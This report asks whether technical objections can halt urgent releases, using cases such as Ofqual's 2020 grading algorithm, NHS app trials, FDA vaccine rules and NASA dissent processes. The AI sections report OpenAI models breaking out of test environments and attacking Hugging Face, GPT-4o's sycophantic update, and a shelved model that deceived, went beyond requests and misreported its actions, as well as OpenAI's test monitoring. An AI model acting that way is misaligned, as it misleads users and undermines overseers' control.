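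According to the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) from 2 September, Ofqual sent ministers an options paper on 16 March. Julie Swan, one of its directors, told MPs that Ofqual had told ministers that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for all pupils would be "challenging, if not impossible". Ofqual's first choice was to hold exams with pupils spaced apart, its second was to delay them, and its third was to use calculated grades. Roger Taylor, its chair, said Ofqual had also raised the idea of a teacher's certificate, which would not have imitated an exam grade. On 18 March the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the exams and chose calculated grades. He later directed Ofqual to keep results in line with earlier years.

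Ofqual had a good reason to adjust teachers' estimates. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that the unadjusted estimates would have raised the share of A* grades at A-level from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how each pupil would do on a good day. Taylor gave the example of 1,000 pupils who each have an 80% chance of an A. Teachers can reasonably predict an A for all of them, but in a normal year about 200 would miss it, and no one can tell in advance which ones.

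### How the grading model worked

Teachers gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. For all but small groups, the model used only the ranking. It first worked out what share of the school's past pupils had reached each grade or better, using three years of results for A-levels. It then adjusted those shares if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams. For each grade, the calculation was:

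P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of past pupils who got that grade or better, and p is the share predicted from those pupils' earlier exam results. q is the same prediction for the 2020 pupils, and r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results were available. The model assigned grades down the ranking, starting with the highest grade and moving to the next when it had used up that grade's share.

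In an example from the full Ofqual report, 17 of a school's 89 past pupils, or 19.1%, had an A or A*. Suppose earlier exam results predicted that 25% of those pupils and 30% of the 2020 class would get these grades, and that the records were complete. P, the predicted share for the 2020 class, is then 24.1%, so about seven pupils in a class of 30 would get an A or A*. Four of the 89 had failed with a U, so about one pupil in the new class would also get a U, whatever grade the teacher had given, unless the class had much better earlier results than past pupils. For the same reason, an outstanding pupil at a school with no recent A* grades could be unable to get an A*.

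Groups of fewer than 15 pupils had too little data for this method, so the model gave more weight to their teachers' generous grades. Small classes are more common in private schools, so those schools gained from the exception. Taylor maintained that the overall adjustment still reduced private schools' advantage compared with using teachers' grades alone.

### What the accuracy tests showed

Ofqual tested about a dozen approaches on data from earlier years, where it could compare predicted grades with real ones. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the chosen model came within one grade for more than 90% of pupils, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. Coming within one grade is a loose standard, since giving a C to all 89 past pupils at the school in Ofqual's example would have met it for 70% of them.

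A single grade can decide whether a pupil with a university offer gets the place. Taylor estimated that roughly a third of pupils would get a grade one higher or one lower than an exam would have given them. The true share was probably higher. *How reliable are component grades as predictors of qualification grades* explains that Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it used the order of pupils' actual exam results instead. The test therefore assumed that every teacher would have ranked every pupil correctly. George Constantinides of Imperial College London, quoted by the Science Media Centre, said this overestimated the model's accuracy.

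Ofqual was reassured to find that its model was about as accurate as ordinary exam marking, in which a different senior examiner would often give a different grade. But pupils whom the model graded wrongly in 2020 had no exam script that someone could re-mark to check the grade.

The model did reasonably well at keeping national results steady and stopping schools from gaining an advantage by grading generously, but it was not ready to decide an individual pupil's future. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's research director, told MPs that its checks had marked about 0.2% of results as potentially anomalous, such as those of strong pupils in historically weak schools. Ofqual left these to appeals after receiving legal advice that extra rules to correct them would be arbitrary. The 0.2% covered only pupils who looked unusual, and far more pupils than that received a wrong grade.

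### The statisticians' offer

The Royal Statistical Society had offered help early. In *RSS alerts Ofqual to the statistical issues relating to exam grading*, Witherspoon (2020), a vice-president of the society, published an email sent to Ofqual and the education department on 9 April. The email listed problems including uncertain rankings in the middle of a class, schools with few pupils in a subject, and schools that had recently improved. Witherspoon also proposed two professors of statistics for an advisory group.

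Ofqual asked the two experts to sign a confidentiality agreement. Ashby and Witherspoon (2020) wrote that the agreement would have barred them from revealing unpublished discussions for five years, including how officials had set the limit on grade inflation. The society asked about these terms on 13 May. The reply came 51 days later, and the society considered it too general to answer its questions. Ofqual called the agreement a normal way to let people speak freely, and said members could comment on the model once its details were public.

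Both accounts of the agreement can be correct, because under it the experts could have criticised the published formula but not disclosed an argument over a rejected alternative. Ofqual had ten outside advisers, including a member of the society's education policy group. But in a letter of 14 August asking the statistics regulator for a review, Ashby and Witherspoon said that too few of the advisers were independent of government and the exam bodies. The regulator agreed to review the model, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS secures review of exam grading algorithm*.

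The society's email set out risks and offered help but did not tell Ofqual to abandon the model, so it is not evidence that experts were overruled. Ofqual's own advice in March comes closer, because it was a recorded warning from qualified people that a minister received before choosing the method. But Ofqual had listed that method as a possible last resort and had set no level of error at which it would refuse to issue grades.

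### The withdrawal and the evidence to Parliament

A-level results came out on 13 August. HuffPost's *Gavin Williamson Overruled Advice Not To Cancel Exams, Says Ofqual Chair* reported that the model had lowered about 40% of teachers' grades and hit poorer teenagers disproportionately. The committee's chair noted that the model cut the share of grades at C and above by 10.42 percentage points for poorer pupils and 8.34 for richer ones. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that richer pupils lost more at A and A*. Meadows said the gaps between groups in the final grades were much the same as in earlier years. Poorer pupils could therefore lose more against their teachers' predictions without doing unusually badly by past standards.

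Scotland had already abandoned its own adjusted grades. On 12 August Williamson promised that pupils in England could appeal using mock exam results, although Ofqual had advised that it was not confident it could make this work. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on Saturday 15 August and took them down that night. Its board decided on Sunday to abandon the model, and the government announced the change on Monday 17 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

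Taylor and Williamson gave Parliament different accounts. The table compares Ofqual's evidence of 2 September with Williamson's of 16 September, from the second session of the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020).

| Question | Ofqual | Williamson and the department |
|---|---|---|
| Who ended the exams? | Williamson decided "without further consultation" after Ofqual's advice | They met Ofqual on 17 March and spoke to its chief regulator the next day, who said summer exams were not viable |
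| Did ministers know the risks? | Yes: weekly meetings, a warning on 1 May of widespread dissatisfaction, and a Downing Street briefing on 7 August | The department saw very little data before results week |
| Why did the rules for appeals disappear? | Williamson telephoned and asked for a change after his office had approved them | He wanted them widened and did not ask Ofqual to remove them |

The accounts of what ministers knew are compatible, because ministers could have been warned of a type of error without seeing how many pupils it affected. But such a warning makes it hard to accept the claim, reported in FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco*, that ministers first learned of problems a couple of days after pupils got their results.

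Taylor told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe the public would ever accept grades set by an algorithm, and that a better algorithm would not have helped. Scotland's experience supports this, because its method gave teachers' grades more weight and still failed. But the public was angry partly because a large share of individual grades were likely to be wrong, which Ofqual knew. Duong objects in *How bad were Ofqual's grades* that the regulator did not publish its accuracy figures until results day. Ofqual said that releasing the full details sooner would have let some pupils work out their grades, but that does not explain why it withheld the national accuracy figures, which came from tests on 2019 data.

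### Rick Bright and hydroxychloroquine

Rick Bright ran the American agency that funds the development of medicines for health emergencies. In a May 2020 whistleblower complaint, he said that on 23 March the health department had relayed a White House demand to make chloroquine drugs, including hydroxychloroquine, widely available for COVID-19. Bright objected that nobody had good evidence the drugs worked against the disease, and that they had known risks, including dangerous heart rhythms.

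Bright and FDA officials narrowed the plan, so the emergency authorisation of 28 March covered only hospital patients for whom a clinical trial was not available or feasible. In April the department moved Bright to a more limited job. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, ten days after RECOVERY's negative result. It concluded that the drugs were unlikely to be effective for that use and that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks.

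The health department replied that Bright had personally requested the authorisation. He had, but he described it as a compromise to prevent something worse. Bright filed the complaint after the transfer, but it included emails from March and April, so the case does not depend only on memory. Bright and the department settled in 2021, and no court decided why he was transferred.

Officials partly overrode Bright's objection. They went ahead without the evidence he wanted, but his objection kept the authorisation from covering ordinary pharmacies and made it easier to end. The later trials showed that Bright was right to doubt the drug, but a doctor who tried it in March was not necessarily acting unreasonably, since nobody had the results then.

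### The first NHS contact-tracing app

In spring 2020 the health service's technology unit, NHSX, built an app that used Bluetooth signals to record which phones had been near each other. If a user reported symptoms, a simple scoring algorithm determined whom to warn. Outside engineers doubted the app would work on iPhones, because Apple's software restricts what an app can do with Bluetooth while the phone is locked or the user has another app open. Singapore's app had already run into this problem.

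Apple and Google offered a tool that avoided the iPhone restriction, but it kept records of contacts on people's phones. NHSX wanted a central database, which would have helped officials study how the virus was spreading. It said its engineers had found a way round the restriction.

A trial began on the Isle of Wight in early May. On 18 June the government dropped the app and announced that the app had detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. If half the phones were iPhones, it would have missed about 60% of nearby phones. The Apple and Google tool detected 99% of both types but was worse at judging distance.

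The objection succeeded because officials had limited the first release to an island and tested the disputed claim there. Ministers could still have launched the app nationally, but they would have had to defend the 4% figure. Switching also meant waiting for the replacement, which did not reach England and Wales until 24 September. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the replacement had prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections by the end of December 2020, depending on the method used.

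### The two-month rule for vaccines

By September 2020 several COVID-19 vaccines were in large trials, and President Donald Trump was suggesting that one might be ready before the election on 3 November. FDA scientists wanted companies to wait until they had followed at least half the participants for two months or more after the final dose. Side effects from vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, and the follow-up would also show whether protection lasted beyond the first immune response.

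The White House delayed the guidance for about two weeks, and Trump said the plan sounded political. The FDA had already told the companies what standard it expected them to meet. On 6 October it included the standard in papers for a public meeting of its outside vaccine advisers, and the White House cleared the formal guidance the same day. Trump called the guidance a "political hit job" but did not reverse it.

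Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, applied for authorisation on 20 November once it had the safety data, and received authorisation on 11 December. The rule delayed the application by at most about 11 days, at a time when more than a thousand Americans were dying of Covid-19 each day. The delay probably led to some deaths, but far fewer than the number who died in those 11 days, because fewer doses would have been available earlier and people needed weeks to build up protection.

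The wait also didn't uncover a dangerous vaccine. Doctors found the rare heart inflammation linked to Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines only in 2021, after millions of people had received them. The best argument for the rule is that nobody knew in October what the data would show, and that a vaccine rushed out before an election might have lost the trust of people who needed it.

### Why some objections held

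| Case | Type of system | Specific claim, recorded at the time | Did the decision-maker know? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Neither AI nor algorithm | Yes: do not launch below 53°F | Thiokol's and Marshall's managers did, but top launch officials did not | Overridden | Seven deaths |
| Exam grades | Simpler algorithm | Partly: a warning about fairness, with no limit on errors | Yes | Minister chose Ofqual's last resort | Withdrawn four days after A-level results |
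| Hydroxychloroquine | Neither | Yes: no good evidence of benefit, and known heart risks | Yes | Partly overridden: hospital use only | Authorisation revoked after 79 days |
| NHS app | Simpler algorithm | Yes: unreliable detection on iPhones | Yes | Trial first, then heeded | Replaced in September |
| Vaccine guidance | Neither | Yes: two months' median follow-up | Yes | Heeded after resistance | Vaccines authorised in December |

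Having a standard in place before the decision was due helped more than making a specific claim. Boisjoly's claim was as specific as any of the others, but it was not enough. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch rule "on the eve of launch". Trump made a similar complaint about the FDA, but the agency had told companies about its rule before any of them had results, so it could not have chosen the rule to block a particular vaccine.

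The objections that succeeded also had support from someone the decision-makers could not easily overrule. Vaccine makers needed the FDA's authorisation and had publicly promised not to seek it too early. Apple controlled the iPhone's software, regardless of what British ministers wanted. Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch, but NASA was its customer.

Officials found it easier to give way to objections when they had a practical alternative. The government could switch to Apple and Google's tool, and the White House could expect a vaccine within weeks. Williamson had no such easy choice in March 2020, because exams risked spreading the virus and delaying them could have held up university places. Five hand-picked cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most.

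Ofqual's legal independence did not guarantee that it would refuse a minister's direction. Taylor told MPs that it could refuse one that directly contradicted its legal duties, including its duty to maintain public confidence in grades. But he thought that refusing in the spring because the public might not accept the results would have exceeded a regulator's proper role. By the time Ofqual's board decided in August that it could not defend the policy, pupils already had their grades and universities were giving away their places.

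## Can AI companies' own staff stop an urgent release?

Staff at AI companies can warn the people in charge, but usually cannot stop a release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has released one model despite its testers' doubts and held another back because of safety results. Most of the evidence concerns launch dates and competition between developers. In none of the cases below was a company deciding whether to release an unready model while people were dying because they lacked it.

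If a company has launched a product on schedule over its staff's objections, it would probably do the same in a crisis. Delaying a chatbot by a few weeks costs the company money but seldom hurts anyone else, and executives who won't wait then probably won't wait when the delay is harming outsiders. Cases where staff stopped a release are weaker evidence, because a company that held back a product when only revenue was at stake might still release one during a pandemic. Neither inference is certain, since executives may take more care when lives are at stake and governments are watching.

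### Warnings about the monitoring of tests

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a short version of a *New York Times* investigation. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations.

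This case nearly meets the previous section's five conditions for a documented override. The *Times* saw the messages, the complaint was fairly specific, executives answered it, and the outcome is known. But the employees are unnamed, and it is unclear whether the monitoring they wanted would have prevented the attacks.

OpenAI has since confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) for models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators.

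If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is the clearest power OpenAI's staff have to stop anything, and it works well under time pressure because the default is to pause if staff are unsure. However, it applies to training runs and tests, not product launches. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so the employees' request may have been expensive as well as slow to meet.

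An objection can also fail because nobody answers it in time. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, described such a case to the New York City Council under subpoena. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Turner had sent Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. Hassabis passed the proposals to two senior policy executives. By Turner's account, the executives never finished evaluating them, and "Google signed while they waited".

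Turner wanted limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so this was mainly an objection to how the model would be used, not a claim that it would fail technically. The account also comes from only one side. But the same thing could easily happen to a technical objection in an emergency, because if a review does not suspend the decision, the people who want to go ahead only have to wait for the deadline.

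### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because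 users liked it. OpenAI later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also added those ratings to the training signals, and believes this helped make the model too agreeable. A model trained to please users would tend to do well in such a test, much as CrowdStrike's checker shared the mistake it was meant to catch.

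OpenAI released the full update over only two days, which left little time to notice the fault while few people were using it. But the company withdrew it quickly. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That is fair in hindsight, but a feeling that something is off does not meet the definition of a technical objection, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would hold back many good updates. Waiting a few days would have been better, so that the testers could work out what was bothering them and someone could build a test for it. OpenAI mentions no emergency or outside deadline, so the delay would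 have harmed almost nobody.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to consider blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgment. It had previously used deception evaluations mainly to track progress. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for volunteers. These rules give testers' doubts more weight but do not let testers block a launch themselves.

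### The August 2026 pause

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and a worrying result in its own evaluations, OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased Astra model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) says the company could no longer rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

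On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported a wider pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened and tested its research systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the incident and the evaluation results, not to objections from particular employees, so although the company was able to pause, this case does not show that its staff could force it to.

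The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra but let some training continue under new controls. It could argue that these controls were the safeguards the policy required, but OpenAI itself wrote them and judged them sufficient. In 2025 the company also expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level, and in mid-August 2026 it was still describing changes to the policy as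 future work.

Holding Astra back had a downside for people outside the company, which makes this the closest of these cases to an acute crisis. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix flaws as AI-assisted attacks increased. If a worm were spreading through hospitals, the people defending them would press OpenAI to lift those limits within hours. The August pause is weak evidence of how the company would respond.

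### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A stop also held on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions accurately.

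The Associated Press attributed the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) also reports Jain's explanation that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is the best evidence that staff can stop a release. The reasons also fit the rules OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, which made deception a possible ground for blocking a launch. The comparison with the earlier model gave the researchers a specific finding to cite, which the GPT-4o testers had lacked.

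Still, the decision probably hurt OpenAI less than most delays would. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for 25 days, so customers already had a very capable model. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Earlier that month, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and the industry was under pressure over the misuse of its models, so releasing a model with known faults would have been embarrassing. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

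Outside researchers welcomed the decision but did not want such choices left to the company. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's agreed with the decision but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the company's standard was. In November, OpenAI had four outside research groups begin evaluating its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes these evaluations as independent.

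### Departing staff and the final say

Less than a week after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, David Robinson, who had recently resigned from its safety staff, published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling the company's culture broken. Robinson had spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. He objected to its reliance on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear, and wanted protections closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

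OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The August pause and the September decision support the second claim, but Robinson's complaint about pace could still be right, because a company can hold back one model and still give its reviewers too little time to examine the others. Robinson knew the process well, but he was also making a case for leaving, and others who worked on the same launches may disagree.

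Other former insiders criticize a similar habit across the industry. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council that "move fast, break things, fix them later" suits a photo-sharing app but not advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked at OpenAI, testified that companies may not notice when their safety work has failed. If he is right, giving staff more power to object would only partly help, because they cannot object to faults they haven't found.

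OpenAI's written rules leave the decision to release a model with its leaders. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each major model and recommends whether to deploy it. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a release by delaying its advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

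The group therefore has no technical veto. The framework's fast track for urgent reviews is meant for risks of severe harm that develop quickly, not for rushed releases. A chief executive who wanted to release a model in a crisis would not need it, because the ordinary rules already allow a decision without the group. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so they might learn of an override, but perhaps only after the release.

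### What the emergency clauses allow

Developers have also written down when they might relax their own restrictions. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause scaling its models if their capabilities outpaced its safety measures. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency" that AI could help to stop, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

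That clause was written for something close to an acute crisis, while later clauses respond mainly to competition. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also announce the change, stay more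 protective than the rival and share information to show that it is. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. OpenAI kept the 2025 framework in use alongside its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that covers European requirements.

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 went further by dropping the company's commitment to pause on its own. The company now plans to delay development if its leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, has no separate emergency clause, but under the framework the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar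 ones.

| Policy | Finding that allows weaker restrictions | Who decides | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor makes global catastrophe likely and imminent, and AI can help to stop it | The clause names nobody, but the board approves changes to the policy | Governments, by consultation, and the public as far as possible |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival lacks comparable safeguards, and weakening OpenAI's own adds no meaningful risk | Chief executive or delegate, and the board can reverse the decision | The public |
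| Anthropic, February 2026 | No special finding, unless Anthropic leads the race and the risk is significant | Anthropic's leaders | The public, through regular risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No specific finding, but adoption may depend on other developers | The company's governance bodies | Governments, as an aim, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |

None of the four policies gives technical staff a veto over the exception or sets an expiry date for it. Anthropic's 2023 clause had the strictest trigger and was the only one to require consultation with governments. OpenAI's has the most detailed conditions, but in a fast-moving crisis the company might struggle to confirm much about a rival's unpublished safeguards. Its limit on added risk could also let small increases compound. If five developers in turn each accept a 10% increase as too small to matter,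 the total risk rises by about 61%.

### Should a safer developer release first?

These clauses rest partly on an argument that a careful developer should sometimes deploy early to counter a reckless one. Anthropic has long defended its place at the frontier on similar grounds, saying it is better to have safety-focused developers there than to leave it to others. The strongest case for this is defensive. If a reckless company releases a powerful hacking model, the danger exists whatever anyone else does, and a safer company's model could help hospitals and banks fix their software before criminals attack. Customers might also choose the safer product over the reckless one.

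Suppose a rival's reckless release causes 100 units of expected harm. If a safer developer then releases its own model before testing is finished, that model adds 30 units but prevents 50 of the rival's, so the total falls to 80. Once the rival has released, the safer developer should therefore release too. But if it releases first and the rival would never have done so, it causes 30 units of harm without preventing any, leaving aside the model's ordinary benefits.

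If the safer developer gets only one chance to act, releasing first is better when there is more than a 60% chance that the rival will release anyway. If it can wait and respond later, at a slightly higher total harm of 85, it needs to be about 86% sure that the rival will release. If its own release would also provoke a rival that would otherwise have waited, the threshold rises to about 94%. Acting on a forecast therefore requires much more confidence than most companies can have about a competitor's plans. OpenAI's clause is better in this respect than Anthropic's 2024 text because it requires confirmation that the rival has already acted, while Anthropic's also covered a rival that was only about to act.

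The usual objection is that every developer can say the same. Two equally careful companies could each believe that the other is reckless. Both would then release early and cause up to 60 units of harm where waiting would have caused none. The argument could still be right, since one company may really be safer than another. But a developer's belief that it is safer cannot justify an exception, because a reckless developer could sincerely believe it too. The figures of 30 and 50 would also come from the company that wants to release. If the model prevented only 25 units of harm instead of 50, releasing it would raise the total from 100 to 105.

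An outside body that could compare the two developers' safeguards would answer much of this objection. The defensive argument also supports a narrower release than companies might want. Hospitals and software maintainers could get early access, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing, while the public waited for the tests to finish. That would provide much of the protection with less opportunity for misuse, though people could still steal the model or abuse their access.

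Developers could also agree to wait together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies at a staff meeting in September 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Siddiqui, though agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI has since backed compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. An agreement would make a rival's early release less likely and so weaken the case for releasing first, but only if each company could check that the others were complying.

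## Which arrangements keep a technical veto in force under urgency?

OpenAI's safety advisers can recommend against a release but cannot block it. NASA gives some engineers more power than that, and the US nuclear regulator gives staff who disagree a right to a formal answer. Both agencies work on slow, expensive engineering, where a delay seldom causes deaths, so they have mostly dealt with schedule and commercial pressure.

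### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck a wing during launch, and managers did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The inquiry recommended an independent engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, so that its engineers would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

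*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a 2023 seminar by Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes how NASA responded to the recommendation. NASA first planned a system of independent warrant holders, modelled on the US Navy's submarine safety programme. It later moved to an arrangement closer to Goddard's own, in which project managers, engineers, and safety staff balance one another. The engineering and safety branches have their own funding and reporting lines. A lead systems engineer may work on a project every day but receives technical authority from engineering managers, not the project manager.

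A project manager cannot ignore that engineer. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explains an earlier version of the rules, under which a technical authority's direction on its own requirements was binding on the project. The manager could accept the direction or ask for a review at a higher level. This is close to a technical veto, since the people who want to go ahead cannot set the direction aside on their own. But the engineering and project lines both end with NASA's Administrator, who can decide in favour of the launch.

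Any NASA employee who disagrees with a decision can also file a formal dissent, and NASA forbids retribution for doing so. The employee first notifies the relevant technical authority. The two sides then agree on a written account of the dispute, set out their views of the risks, and identify exactly where they disagree. A manager then decides. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal level by level, as far as the Administrator. The technical authority has to guide the dissenter through the process, make sure decision-makers get the necessary data in time, and ensure that the outcome is recorded.

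The process also helps managers, because a formal filing forces somebody to decide. Hyde and colleagues warn of "churn", in which people keep fighting a settled decision without filing a dissent, or threaten to file one in order to delay it.

The dissent process is less well suited to an emergency. It begins only after a decision, and the steps that Hyde and colleagues list include neither a deadline nor an automatic pause. Dissenters are also expected to bring a well-supported argument, which puts much of the burden of proof on them, as it was on Thiokol's engineers the night before the Challenger launch.

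### What Starliner revealed

Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried astronauts in June 2024. Days before launch, engineers had found a helium leak and a "design vulnerability" by chance, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*. NASA and Boeing went ahead. As the capsule approached the International Space Station, several of its thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement.

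NASA spent weeks deciding whether the two astronauts could safely return in Boeing's Starliner capsule. It had time to deliberate and another way to bring them home. It brought the capsule back empty, and the crew returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. The Spokesman-Review reported that NASA's outside safety panel commended the decision.

The agency's investigation, published in February 2026, was much harsher about the programme as a whole. Administrator Jared Isaacman said the most troubling failures were in decision-making and leadership, and that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Witnesses described colleagues berating safety engineers and ignoring dissent, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Separate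 funding and reporting lines had been in place for years by then, so they are not enough to make managers listen.

According to the latest annual report from NASA's safety panel, technical authority requires independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) adds that the panel doubted NASA could maintain effective oversight while losing staff and facing uncertain budgets. The panel also wants NASA to declare mishaps promptly, according to NASA, which did not classify the Starliner flight as a serious mishap until 20 months after launch. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* reports that the agency has since announced changes to its reporting chains to "accelerate mission delivery". It is not yet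 clear how the reorganisation will affect the engineers' independence.

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagree with a draft can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has taken a position, they can file a "differing professional opinion", as NRC explains.

Under the NRC (2023) directive on differing opinions, an employee or contractor first raises an objection informally with a supervisor. If that fails, they submit a form, and the agency assigns the case to a senior manager. The manager consults the objector in setting up a panel of employees who know the subject. After the panel reports its conclusions, the manager decides the case, gives reasons, and sets dates for any follow-up. The objector can then appeal to the agency's top career official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

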